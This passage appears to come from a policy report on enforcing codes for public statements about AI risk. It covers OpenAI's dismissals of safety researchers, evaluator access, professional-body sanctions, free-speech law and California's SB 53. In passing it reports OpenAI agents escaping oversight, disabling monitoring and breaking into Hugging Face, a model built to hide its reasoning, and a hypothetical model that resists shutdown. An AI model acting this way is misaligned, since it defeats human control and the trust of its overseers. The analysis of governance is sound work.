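The disappearing messages are weak evidence of a leak. Korbak calls them a basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley. If, to use invented figures, 80 per cent of innocent researchers and 95 per cent of leakers use them, finding them on a researcher's phone would raise the probability that the researcher leaked from 20 per cent to only about 23 per cent. OpenAI could reasonably require staff to keep a record of what they tell an auditor and punish those who don't, but failing to keep a record is a lesser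 offence than leaking, and staff need to know the rule beforehand.

OpenAI has not said who decided to dismiss Korbak. He says the head of safety told him that the company no longer trusted him. He had earlier complained internally that METR would not get enough access, while the vice-president of research and safety wanted to keep outside groups from seeing OpenAI's intellectual property. That is an ordinary disagreement between colleagues, and nothing suggests that it led to his dismissal. It is still a good reason to have somebody with no stake, from outside the safety and research teams, decide such cases.

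All three say they received no written explanation. OpenAI says in its defence that it keeps employment matters private. There are sound reasons not to publish accusations against named people, but those reasons do not apply to a private letter to the person accused.

An earlier case suggests why a company might avoid giving reasons for firing staff. In April 2024 OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information, as Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported. Both had worked on its superalignment team, which studied how to control AI far more capable than people. Aschenbrenner said he had shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. He says that OpenAI told him explicitly why he was being dismissed, and that the real cause was that he took security concerns to the board. Mowshowitz thinks the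 explanation made OpenAI look worse and may have influenced how it handled the 2026 case. Outsiders could at least argue in 2024 about whether sharing that document deserved dismissal, but this time they don't know what to argue about. Companies will stay silent if explaining a decision embarrasses them and silence doesn't, so a code has to require them to give reasons.

AIWI found that OpenAI's published policy has no right of appeal. The researchers' letter was a kind of improvised appeal, since it went to the people responsible for overseeing safety. OpenAI's research leaders replied publicly the next day and stood by their decision. OpenAI has not disclosed whether the Safety and Security Committee looked at the evidence itself.

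On the known facts, OpenAI fails the test on reasons and probably the one on appeals, and only partly meets those on the written rule and the hearing. It may still have been right to dismiss the employees. If one of them described Astra's design to someone not authorized to hear it, most technology companies would have done the same.

A drafter could avoid most of these problems with a few rules:

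- Tell the person in writing which rule is at issue, what they allegedly did and roughly when.
- Ask only for messages that bear on that allegation. A personal phone may also hold messages to a lawyer or a regulator.
- Have someone outside the person's own line of management decide.
- Give the person written reasons, and let them publish the reasons with any secrets removed.
- Allow an appeal to a committee of the board.

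The main objection to written notice is that it gives a real leaker time to delete evidence. The company can reduce this risk by preserving its own records first and suspending the person on full pay for a few days. But it cannot preserve what is on a personal phone, so some leakers will escape.

### Why an evaluator is harder to classify than a reporter

An employee who gives a reporter a secret knows that the company hasn't authorized the reporter to have it. But an evaluator such as METR has a contract, has already seen some secrets and needs to ask for others, and its work is useful only if employees help. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that METR's investigators had a total of six days on site in the summer. A contact who answered only the questions in the contract would have wasted much of that time.

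Greenblatt's several roles made the problem worse. He was METR's contractor on the Hugging Face logs, a senior researcher at another organisation, a public critic who had called for an investigation, and the author of a proposal about readable reasoning that Balesni was promoting inside OpenAI. (METR has since hired him, and he denies having leaked anything confidential to The Information.) Korbak was supposed to talk to Greenblatt about the logs, and Balesni says he had permission to discuss the proposal with him. Neither permission clearly covered Astra's design, but all three subjects concern whether people can see what a model is thinking, so a conversation could quickly drift from one to another.

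OpenAI's policy does not distinguish evaluators from reporters. Under a better code, the employer would consider separately whether the recipient owed the company confidentiality, whether the subject was within the agreed scope, and whether the employee used an agreed channel. Using the wrong app to discuss an agreed subject with a contracted evaluator deserves a warning. Revealing a model's design to somebody with no duty to keep it secret may deserve dismissal. Going slightly out of scope with a contracted evaluator falls between the two, and an employer should treat it as an honest mistake unless the employee had been told to stop.

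The strongest argument against such leniency is that an evaluator could pass a secret on to colleagues, or to a competitor they later work for. Even Anthropic, which told its staff in October to share information with METR's embedded team, excluded some categories, including model architectures, because it thought the risk of a leak was too high. But Anthropic's staff know which subjects to avoid and can talk about the rest.

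### Congress, California and the November agreements

Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, said on the day the news broke that OpenAI appeared to be "firing whistleblowers", Common Dreams reported. On 29 October he and 19 other House Democrats sent Sam Altman 11 sets of questions, with answers due by 13 November. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it a reason for dismissal, none of which OpenAI has made public. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that they also asked whether it had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. A letter from individual members cannot compel an answer, but committees can issue subpoenas, and Democrats will run the committees from January.

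The lawmakers also wanted Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. A company could not safely promise that without defining "safety information", because the design of a model that hides its reasoning is both safety information and a trade secret.

California sued OpenAI in mid-November. The state's Attorney General said the company had lost control of its models in 80 incidents and had a culture that put growth ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The complaint is about the incidents, which is a separate question from whether the dismissals were lawful.

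OpenAI introduced its new rules for outside contacts on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study or test AI models. The researchers had feared that the company would use their dismissal to end its work with METR, but it did not. They had also feared that it would give outside auditors much more limited access. Whether it did depends on the comparison, because the November terms offer far more than six days on site but less than the "employee-like access" that Altman had promised on 12 September. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to what Altman promised.

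According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo may talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance, and must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches its team. Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

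These rules would have helped Korbak, because an approved employee knows that the contact is permitted. They do much less for an engineer who is not on the list and wants to tell Apollo about a failed test without her manager finding out. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that no standards yet exist for this kind of work. Its approach makes accidental leaks less likely, since only a few people need briefing. But the company then chooses which employees speak to the auditor, and an auditor who hears only from them may never learn what to ask. Anthropic's rule, which lets staff talk about anything except listed subjects, is the better one to copy.

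Under a published process, Transluce, an outside assessor, can take a dispute about access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI's own staff have no published process for challenging a dismissal.

### Did the dismissals frighten other staff?

Korbak told The Wall Street Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. Wang worried that employees would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. Both have a grievance and were describing how others feel. Mowshowitz noticed that no current staff had commented publicly, but they may have thought it improper to discuss colleagues, or have believed the company.

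The case gives no clear evidence that OpenAI punishes staff for their opinions. Wang was one of 394 OpenAI employees who signed the July petition, so signing cannot by itself explain her dismissal. None of the reasons the three say they heard concerned their public posts, but a company looking for a pretext would also avoid mentioning the posts. Balesni said part of him wished it had been "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep".

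The dismissals could make staff afraid whatever OpenAI's motive was. If engineers knew that the company had dismissed someone for describing Astra's design to an outsider, they would avoid doing the same. If they know only that three people lost their jobs after talking to outside safety researchers, they may avoid those researchers altogether, even on subjects that the company wants them to discuss. Outsiders cannot tell how many engineers have reacted this way. OpenAI could reduce the fear without accusing anyone by publishing what staff may tell an evaluator, through which channels, and which breaches lead to dismissal.

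## Running a professional body's complaints and sanctions

A professional body that takes up a complaint about a member's public claim has far fewer powers and resources than OpenAI had in its leak inquiry. It cannot ask to see anyone's phone or search a company's messages, it relies on volunteers for much of the work, and the most it can do is exclude the member. Its one advantage over an employer is that it does not sell the model under discussion.

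### ACM's procedure, from complaint to appeal

ACM's ethics committee finished rewriting its enforcement policy in March 2024, according to Wolf's *Annual Report of the Committee on Professional Ethics* (Marty Wolf chairs the committee). Anyone working from an older copy will find the wrong people making the decisions. The text that ACM had in force in August 2022 still helps to show the whole sequence:

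1. Somebody files a complaint, normally within 180 days, stating the facts and which principles the member broke. The accused must belong to ACM or one of its special interest groups. The committee's chair can also open a case without a complaint.
2. The chair reviews it and may drop it at their sole discretion, usually because the facts are too thin or the complaint was made in bad faith. The accused gets a copy either way.
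3. The chair, after consulting ACM's chief executive, may offer the accused a way to put things right. If the accused accepts, the case ends there, in confidence.
4. Otherwise staff or committee members hold an inquiry, which ACM tries to finish within six months. They can interview both sides, read documents and consult experts who are ACM members.
5. The chair decides whether the member broke the Code and recommends a penalty. The options include a letter of admonishment, counselling, community service, a ban from conferences or publications, suspension and expulsion.
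6. A member who disagrees gets a hearing before ACM's governing Council or, if ACM offers it and the member agrees, before three Council members picked at random.
7. The member can appeal to ACM's President within 30 days.

The type of hearing greatly affected an accused member's chances. Two of the three panel members could find against the accused, but the full Council needed the votes of three-quarters of all its members, so an absence had the same effect as a vote for the accused. Suppose that 20 people sat on Council and that each independently had a 60 per cent chance of seeing a breach. The full Council would find a breach about 13 per cent of the time and the panel about 65 per cent. The gap would be smaller in practice because real members hear the same evidence and influence each other, but an accused member would still have been wise to turn down the quicker panel.

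Since the rewrite, subcommittees of the ethics committee have investigated and decided cases, which looks closer to the panel than to the full Council. An ACM Appeals Committee now hears appeals instead of the President, and it tries to rule within 60 days. An appeal must contain new material or information that might change the result, which the 2022 text did not require, so a member who only thinks the subcommittee weighed the evidence badly may now find it harder to appeal.

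Complaints about papers go through a separate process. Anyone, including non-members, can file one with ACM, but it does not consider anonymous claims and looks only at work it has published or is considering for publication. It may refer complaints about a member's other writing, such as a post on X, to the ethics committee. ACM's page on this process still directs appeals to the President, but an ACM page updated in April 2025 directs them to the Appeals Committee.

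Under the 2022 text, everyone involved in a case, including the accused, is expected to keep it confidential. They may talk to a lawyer or close family who agree to keep the secret, and breaking confidence may count as a breach of the Code. Confidentiality makes sense for harassment, where publicity can hurt the victim, but much less sense when the complaint is about a public statement, because the accused cannot tell readers that someone is seeking sanctions over it. A code on public statements should let the accused reveal the complaint and their answer to it without naming the complainant.

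### A warning goes through the steps

Suppose a university researcher who belongs to ACM posts, "This company's new model will fight any attempt to shut it down. Its safety tests are worthless." Five months later, an engineer at the company complains that the post was misleading (principle 1.3) and a misguided report of risk (principle 1.2).

The complaint was filed on time, concerns a member and cites the Code, so it is within scope. The chair could still drop or postpone it for several reasons. Communications of the ACM, the association's magazine, reported in 2023 that ACM dismisses complaints that seem to be attempts to settle a disagreement between people, and this could easily be one. The 2022 text also allowed ACM to decline or postpone a case if another organisation had a more substantial interest in it or if it was the subject of legal action. A company that sued the researcher would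 therefore give ACM a reason to wait.

If the chair goes ahead, the most useful step is to offer the researcher a chance to correct the post. The researcher could add a line: "This is my extrapolation from published experiments on other models." That would tell readers what the claim is based on, and nobody would have to decide whether the model would resist being shut down.

If she refuses, a subcommittee would have to find people who can judge the claim. In June 2024 the ethics committee had 21 members, only four of them from industry, according to Wolf's report. Few members are likely to have tested a frontier model. The people who know this model best work for the company, and the conflict-of-interest rules would probably exclude any who sat on the committee. The subcommittee can manage without them if it considers only what she knew when she posted. It can ask whether she had read the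 company's test report, why she called the tests worthless, and whether she had any grounds for writing "will" rather than "might".

On those facts, "worthless" is a harsh opinion about a document she has read, and the subcommittee should take no action over it. The prediction is an extrapolation stated as fact, which is at most a minor breach. An admonishment with a request to clarify would be enough, and expelling her would be far out of proportion.

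The process would also be slow. If the inquiry takes the full six months, she appeals at the 30-day limit, and the committee rules 60 days later, the decision comes about 14 months after the post. By then the company will probably have replaced the model.

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) can do nothing about a company spokesperson who says a model is perfectly safe, unless the spokesperson is a member. Someone who complains about a member's false reassurance and loses cannot appeal, because in cases under ACM's Code of Ethics only people whom ACM has sanctioned can do so. In publication cases, both sides can appeal. A code on public statements should copy the publication rule, so that people who complain about reassurances or warnings can appeal if they lose.

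### AAAI, IEEE and BCS

IEEE accepts complaints from any individual with personal knowledge of the facts, and promises not to retaliate against people who raise concerns in good faith. In April 2021 it created a single place for reports, according to *IEEE Revises Reporting Process for Professional Ethics Violations* (2021) in its member magazine, *The Institute*. A hearing board considers the case and the Board of Directors makes the final decision. IEEE's bylaws (2022) list expulsion, suspension, censure and loss of a member's grade among the possible outcomes, and include rules for readmission. This separation gives the accused a second review, though directors who have not heard the witnesses may simply approve what the hearing board sends them.

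AAAI describes its code as "a basis for remediation when violations occur". Under its more specific rules for conferences and events, a subcommittee of AAAI's Executive Council reviews complaints, and the Council can end a person's membership. These rules concern behaviour at AAAI's events, so a complaint about a post on X would have to rely on the general code.

BCS can expel members too, and it awards a chartered title that some British employers look for. A consultant who lost the title could lose some work. But Wolf's report mentions work that began in June 2024 on whether BCS might adopt the ACM Code, so members of the two bodies may soon share a code. If BCS did adopt it, the BCS rules could lose their clause on disrepute and would gain the ACM Code's caution about "misguided" reports of risk.

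A professional body can also use its procedure to defend someone who spoke up. *First-Hand*, on the Engineering and Technology History Wiki (ETHW), includes a volunteer's account of Virginia Edgerton, who lost her job after telling the head of a New York City police dispatch system about a fault that degraded its service. Edgerton phoned the volunteer in 1977, and IEEE's board gave her ethical support in what he describes as the first case of its new Member Conduct Committee. In another account on ETHW, he says that the committee's operations manual later barred it from handling conflicts between employees and employers. He is not sure whether this covers only collective bargaining or any dispute in which an engineer upholds the Code. If it covers any such dispute, IEEE could punish an AI researcher for a reckless warning but could not help one whose employer had punished them for a careful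 warning. Any body that adopts rules on public statements should accept both kinds of case, even if it can only help a dismissed member by publishing an opinion that the member acted properly.

### What the published cases show

No published ACM or IEEE case appears to concern a public statement about risk. The Code case that *Communications of the ACM* described in most detail was about research integrity at a conference. IEEE's *Notice to Membership* (2023) named a senior member suspended for five years and cited only the number of the clause he had broken, which covers harassment. NSPE's opinions on engineers' public remarks give advice on anonymised facts and impose no penalties.

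Complaints under ACM's Code are rare. The magazine's 2023 article reported 5 to 10 a year, of which 2 to 5 were within scope and had enough evidence to investigate. Harassment complaints numbered 10 to 15 a year. Wolf's later report mentions "dozens of meetings" about complaints but gives no totals. The absence of published cases could mean that ACM has never received a complaint about a public warning, that the chair dropped some at the first review, or that members settled privately by clarifying what they said.

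ACM publishes far more about misconduct in papers. Its *Ethics and Plagiarism Update* reports 376 complaints from the 2017 to 2025 fiscal years. ACM upheld 115, rejected 68 and dismissed 95 without investigating them, and 98 were still open. It therefore upheld about 63 per cent of the cases it decided, which took nearly eight months on average. The summaries include the penalties, among them a 25-year ban on contributing to any ACM venue. Researchers can learn from them roughly what penalty to expect for each kind of misconduct, which nobody can do for public statements.

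In 2023 ACM consulted members on a draft policy to publish yearly totals for every kind of complaint and, for serious violations, the nature of the offence, the rough date, the venue and the rule broken. The law firm that reviewed the draft warned that "the risk of a defamation claim is significant" and that people who know something of a case may recognise the accused even without a name. There are so few Code cases that an entry reading "public statements: 1" might identify somebody. A body could group several years together and report complaints about warnings separately from complaints about reassurances. Members could then see whether the code was being used mainly against warnings.

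ACM also keeps a database of people under sanction. Conference chairs and editors have to check it before appointing anyone, but according to SIGCHI, ACM's group for human-computer interaction, they do not learn what the person did or how long the ban lasts. By early 2023, users had made nearly 400,000 queries, and none had returned a person barred from the role in question, according to ACM's *Disclosure Committee Report* (2023). ACM takes this as good evidence that barred people stay away voluntarily, but the result would be the same if ACM had barred very few people.

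### Why expulsion is a weak penalty

A member who considers ACM when deciding whether to post something careless might multiply the chance of a complaint by the chance of a finding against them and by how much expulsion would harm them. All the figures in this table are invented.

| Member | Chance of a complaint | Chance of a finding | Cost of expulsion | Expected cost of the post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
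| Engineer at a frontier developer | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 4 | $1,000 | $0.25 |
| Academic who needs ACM's conferences | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 4 | $200,000 | $50 |
| Doctor who would lose a licence | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 4 | $3 million | $750 |

The assumed chance of a complaint is probably too high. ACM has roughly 100,000 members and at most about 10 Code complaints a year, or 1 for every 10,000 members, covering every kind of misconduct. If ACM became ten times as active, the engineer's expected cost would rise to $2.50, which would still not change anyone's behaviour. The cost of expulsion matters most, and ACM cannot raise it because nobody needs its permission to train a model. By comparison, an engineer who sees even a 1 in 500 chance that their employer will dismiss them over the post, at a cost of $500,000, faces an expected cost of $1,000.

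The calculation leaves out shame, which is probably a professional body's strongest sanction. Being named in a notice to IEEE's whole membership would hurt many engineers more than losing their membership. But shame depends on colleagues agreeing with the verdict. If ACM expelled a researcher for warning about human extinction, the researcher would get media coverage and support from many colleagues.

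A weak penalty also does less damage when the body gets a case wrong, which is an advantage when the standard is as loose as "misguided".

### The Goldwater rule

The American Psychiatric Association (APA) has the best-known professional rule against a whole class of public statements. In 1964 the magazine *Fact* asked 12,356 American psychiatrists whether Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate for president, was psychologically fit for the job. Of the 2,417 who replied, 1,189 said he was not, and the magazine printed some of their diagnoses. None of the diagnoses was based on an examination arranged for the purpose. Goldwater sued for libel and won $1 in compensatory damages and $75,000 in punitive damages.

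Under a rule the APA adopted in 1973, psychiatrists may talk to the public about psychiatric issues in general, but it is unethical for them to give a professional opinion on a public figure unless they have examined the person and have proper authorisation to speak.

In March 2017, two months after Donald Trump took office, the APA's ethics committee read the rule more broadly. It said that psychiatrists can break the rule without offering a diagnosis, because any opinion on a public figure's behaviour, speech or mood counts as professional if it draws on psychiatric training. The committee also rejected an exception for psychiatrists who sincerely believe that someone endangers the country.

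That refusal provoked the main objection. In *The Dangerous Case of Donald Trump*, published that October, twenty-seven psychiatrists and other mental health experts argued that their profession has a duty to warn. They said that if a president is dangerous, the rule stops only the people best able to recognise the danger from speaking, while untrained columnists can say what they like. They added that decades of video may reveal more than an hour's interview.

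The APA replies that diagnosis from a distance is unreliable, makes patients doubt whether psychiatrists will be discreet, and adds to the stigma of mental illness by using it as a political insult. It says a psychiatrist's duty to warn concerns threats that emerge in treatment. The 1964 survey supports the point about reliability, since respondents contradicted one another and Goldwater went on to serve many more years in the Senate without any sign of the illnesses they had described. The objection to the rule is stronger against the 2017 version than the original, because the committee extended it from diagnoses to almost anything a psychiatrist would know how to notice.

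No expulsion or suspension under the Goldwater rule has become public. The APA can discipline only its own members, and some critics resigned. But the rule has had effects outside the APA. Bandy Lee, the psychiatrist who edited the 2017 book, had let her APA membership lapse years before. In 2020 Yale did not renew her unpaid teaching position after a complaint about her posts on Trump and one of his lawyers. According to her lawsuit, which the courts dismissed, her department head told her that she had broken the rule. So people can lose their positions over a code that the professional body never enforces, because employers can apply it themselves. Anybody drafting a code for AI professionals should assume that companies will cite it when they dismiss people.

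An AI body has less reason than the APA to bar members from giving public opinions on models they have not tested. A model has no privacy to protect and cannot suffer stigma, so two of the APA's three reasons do not apply. The third, reliability, requires only that speakers say whether they have tested the model. A ban would be much easier to apply than the "misguided" standard, since a panel could check whether the speaker had run any tests. But the developer decides who can test an unreleased model, and on what terms, so only the company's own staff and its approved evaluators would be allowed to comment on it, and most of them have signed confidentiality agreements.

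### What a trade association can do to a company

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum can set conditions for joining, publish shared guidance on safety, arrange for members to warn each other about flaws and threats, and end a company's membership. It cannot inspect a member without its consent, and it cannot stop a release. Members could agree to fines or audits by contract, but a company that disliked the result could leave.

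Expulsion would be an odd penalty for a company whose spokesperson had given a false reassurance, because the most valuable thing the Forum offers is information about dangers. A company that makes careless claims about safety would then hear about the next flaw later, and its users would bear most of the risk. The other members are also its competitors, so an expulsion may raise the antitrust problems at issue in the US Supreme Court case Northwest Wholesale Stationers.

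The Forum could do more by publishing a short statement when a member's claim did not match the evidence the member had shared. Journalists and customers would notice, and the Forum would not need to decide whether to expel the member. The obstacle is that the member companies fund and run the Forum. Each would expect to be criticised next, and would share less as a result. An association that wanted this power would need to give it to a few outsiders with fixed terms, and limit them to judging factual claims.

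### Proposals to give codes more force

Conferences and journals are the easiest place to start, because their sanctions already reach nonmembers. In one case that ACM has summarised publicly, students used AI tools to produce a list of references and did not check whether the references were real. ACM barred the professor who had failed to oversee the students from all its venues for a year. Many scientists would take such a ban more seriously than a letter from an ethics committee. A conference could also require authors who publicise a paper to disclose their interests and correct false statements about its findings.

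Conditions that a publication venue sets on authors' public statements should cover only claims about the work it is publishing. A conference that barred an author over a forecast of extinction would be using its control over people's careers to police opinion, and a programme committee of busy volunteers is poorly suited to judging such cases. A company could also avoid the sanction by publishing its research on its own website, and an executive who never submits papers would be unaffected.

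BCS has called for technology leaders to face being struck off, as doctors can be. This targets the right people, since chief executives approve most official reassurances. But if BCS removed the chief executive of an AI company from its register, the board would have no legal reason to replace them. The proposal makes sense only alongside a law, or a condition in large contracts, that requires certain jobs to go to registered people.

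In October 2026 a law professor at Fordham University in New York proposed going further, with a licensed AI profession whose members would swear an oath. The oath by itself would change little. Computing graduates can already take the Pledge of the Computing Professional, which ACM's ethics committee recommends to educators, and it adds nothing to the expected costs in the table. It is useful because people can point to it when a manager asks them to sign a statement they do not believe.

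Licensing can protect employees who speak up in a way that a voluntary code cannot. If the law required a licensed person to sign the safety statement for a new model, and a company's own specialist refused, the company could not ask someone in marketing to sign instead. It would have to find another licensed person willing to risk their career by signing.

Licensing would also give a board the power to end careers. In the table, the same careless post is 3,000 times as costly for someone with a licence as it is for the engineer. Careful people would be afraid too, because nobody can be certain how a board will interpret a sentence about extinction. People would argue over who needs a licence, since the work involves programmers, data workers, biologists and policy staff, and the large developers would have the most influence over the entry exam. Companies could also move some of the work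 to countries without the rule.

The sensible version would license only the few people who sign safety statements, and a board could remove them for signing something they knew to be false or had not checked. It would not regulate their forecasts, tone or political opinions, or anything said by people who sign nothing. Members would face a heavy penalty only for the statements that others most depend on.

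## When the state regulates statements about risk

A board that licensed the people who sign AI safety statements would be part of the government, even if every member were an engineer, so in the United States the Constitution would limit what it could punish. A state can also fine companies for false statements about risk without creating a board, as California has been able to do since January 2026. Either way, officials would be judging claims about AI, and many of them have strong opinions on the subject.

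### Why the First Amendment does not limit a private code

The First Amendment forbids Congress to make any law "abridging the freedom of speech", and courts apply the same ban to the states through the Fourteenth Amendment. Both amendments restrict only governments, so a company or professional body can punish someone for a statement that no government could punish.

The Supreme Court confirmed this in *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019). A private non-profit that ran public-access television channels in New York had suspended two film-makers after they made a film criticising it. The Court held, by five votes to four, that the First Amendment did not apply, because running such channels is not something that only governments have traditionally done. A private body can also count as the state if the government compels its decision or makes the decision jointly with it, but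 courts read these exceptions narrowly. In *NCAA v. Tarkanian* (1988), a college sports association had pressed a public university to suspend its basketball coach, and the Court still treated the association as private. The ACM likewise would not count as the state merely because state universities take its sanctions seriously.

There is a good argument for leaving private bodies free to punish speech, since an association of engineers that could never expel members for what they said could not hold them to a standard of honesty. On the other hand, a dismissal can do a researcher far more damage than a fine, and a company doesn't need a judge's approval to dismiss someone. American law has mostly responded with statutes that protect particular kinds of speech by staff, and those leave large gaps.

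The First Amendment binds public employers, so a researcher at a state university has some constitutional protection for a personal post about AI risk that a researcher at Google lacks. *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006) held that this protection does not cover what government staff say as part of their jobs, so a government scientist who tests AI models probably could not rely on it for a warning in an official report.

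The government also may not use a private company to punish speech. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously allowed the gun-rights group to sue a New York regulator who had allegedly pressed insurers to drop it because of its views. A White House official who threatened an AI company until it dismissed a critic would be breaking the same rule, but the critic might never be able to prove it, because the company could usually give its own reason for the dismissal. A month after *Vullo*, in *Murthy v. Missouri*, the Court threw out a case about federal pressure on social media companies because the people suing had not shown that officials, rather than the companies' own policies, had caused the removal of their posts.

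### How far a state may regulate professionals' speech

For years, some courts treated what professionals say in their work as a separate category with weaker First Amendment protection. The Supreme Court rejected that approach in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), a case about a California law that required pregnancy clinics opposed to abortion to give clients certain notices. The Court found no persuasive reason to exempt "professional speech" from the ordinary rules.

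The U.S. Supreme Court went further in *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026). Colorado had barred licensed counsellors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. Anyone in the state could complain to a regulatory board, which could fine counsellors, put them on probation or revoke their licences. Kaley Chiles, a counsellor who uses only conversation, argued that the law controlled what she could say to clients who wanted such help. The lower courts had ruled that the law regulated treatment and affected speech only incidentally, so it needed merely a rational purpose.

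On 31 March the Supreme Court reversed the lower courts by eight votes to one. It found that Colorado was favouring one viewpoint, which governments may almost never do, because the state let counsellors affirm a client's identity but not help to change it. The Court sent the case back for the lower courts to apply a much stricter test.

Colorado had relied on three older kinds of law, and the Court's responses to them matter for anyone who wants to license AI professionals. States have long licensed professions, but licensing traditionally checks a person's qualifications and does not dictate opinions. Informed-consent laws do require doctors to say certain things, but usually plain facts connected with a physical procedure. Malpractice suits can punish bad advice, but the patient must prove that it caused an injury, whereas Colorado could take away a licence for the words alone.

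The Court also warned against making professional consensus the legal limit of speech. Psychiatrists once classified homosexuality as a disorder, so under Colorado's reasoning a state could then have banned counsellors from affirming gay clients. The Court wrote that a standard of care reflects what most practitioners believe today, but "it cannot mark the outer boundary of what they ...". The same concern applies to AI, since ten years ago a state board of AI researchers might well have considered talk of human extinction unprofessional.

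Ketanji Brown Jackson, the only dissenter, argued that states have always regulated medical care and can still do so when the care consists of words. Elena Kagan agreed with the majority but added, in an opinion that Sonia Sotomayor joined, that a law restricting speech on a subject without favouring a side would raise "a different and more difficult question". Neither opinion would much help a state that wants to police public warnings about AI, because both were about care given to patients and clients, and a researcher who posts on X is not providing care.

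After *Chiles*, four rules that a state might consider for licensed AI professionals would probably fare as follows:

- A ban on saying that AI may kill everyone would almost certainly fail, because it favours a viewpoint. So would a ban on saying that it will not.
- A ban on discussing extinction at all would treat both sides alike but would still restrict speech by its content, which normally triggers the strict test.
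- A penalty for signing a required safety statement that the signer knows to be false would probably survive, because it resembles the traditional laws against fraud.
- A duty to publish which safety tests a company ran would have a fair chance as a factual disclosure in commercial speech. It would be weaker if the company had to adopt the state's opinion of the results.

Courts have not settled any of these questions for AI. Bloomberg Law's *Chiles Alters Trajectory for Professional Speech Cases* (2026) predicts that the ruling will make it harder for states to defend laws on medical practice by calling the speech they regulate professional speech. States would face the same difficulty with AI laws. Still, the ruling is consistent with the proposal to license only the people who sign safety statements and to leave their forecasts and opinions unregulated.

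### California's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk

California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers from making "a materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. A frontier developer with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year also may not mislead people about whether it follows its own published safety framework. AGORA, a database of AI laws, gives the full text in *California SB 53* (2025).

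The ban applies to anyone who has used, or begun to use, more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model, which in practice means companies. An employee who posts a personal opinion is not a frontier developer, so the rule would not cover Evan Hubinger's remark that Anthropic had no plan yet. A chief executive who speaks for the company is a harder case, and a court would have to decide whether the statement was the company's.

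The ban does not cover a statement that the developer made in good faith and that was reasonable under the circumstances. A company that sincerely believed a careless claim would therefore not be protected. The legislature added this exception late. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the same round of amendments lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million.

The final maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. The fine applies only to large developers, so SB 53 forbids smaller ones to lie but sets no fine if they do. The amount is small for a large developer, since a company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every half hour.

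A developer could break the rule by exaggerating its model's danger to make the model sound powerful, as well as by hiding a danger. Suppose a company says that its model completed none of 40 long hacking tasks when it completed 12. If that bears on a catastrophic risk, the Attorney General has a straightforward case. But a vague reassurance is much harder to prove false, so a cautious lawyer would advise the company to give one instead. A private code that requires speakers to give the grounds for their claims covers both kinds of statement, so it is worth having even where the state punishes lies.

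A lawyer might go further and advise saying nothing. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a post on LessWrong, argues that the rule gives companies a reason not to discuss catastrophic risk at all, especially when their views differ from prevailing opinion. The objection is sound for interviews and blog posts but weaker for formal documents, because SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model. They can redact trade secrets from these documents but must still address catastrophic risk.

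### Enforcement so far

No company appears to have paid a penalty under the false-statement rule yet. The law's main test so far involved its separate duty to report incidents. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that the state did not think the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models met the threshold for reporting. That fits the law's definitions of an incident, most of which require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The rest cover a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, noted that OpenAI had opposed the law before asking the state to strengthen it.

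Like the whistleblower section, the ban on false statements covers only catastrophic risks, so a company could mislead the public about a smaller danger without breaking the ban.

When California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, he relied on older and broader laws. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) lists two claims, unfair competition and public nuisance. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, a court order, and any profits from the alleged misconduct. It would take 400 of these penalties to equal one maximum fine under SB 53, although a court might count one misleading statement to many customers as many violations. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

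Much of the case concerns OpenAI's reassurances to the public. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI told the public it ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, while ignoring or missing signs that its agents had escaped. If the state proves this, it will have shown that ordinary consumer law can punish a false reassurance about AI. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company had been open about the incident and that the suit seemed to single out OpenAI over a problem every major lab has found, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

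The state also uses OpenAI's candour as evidence. The Associated Press reports that the complaint cites the company's disclosure that its agents had disabled monitoring, and its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. The complaint also quotes a warning by current and former OpenAI employees. A prosecutor can hardly ignore such material, but other companies' lawyers will notice, and some will want their companies to publish fewer reports and their staff to say less. To encourage honest warnings, a state could reduce the penalty for a company that voluntarily disclosed a danger, unless the company had earlier denied it. That exception would keep the rule from excusing the original lie.

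### New York, and attempts to displace state laws

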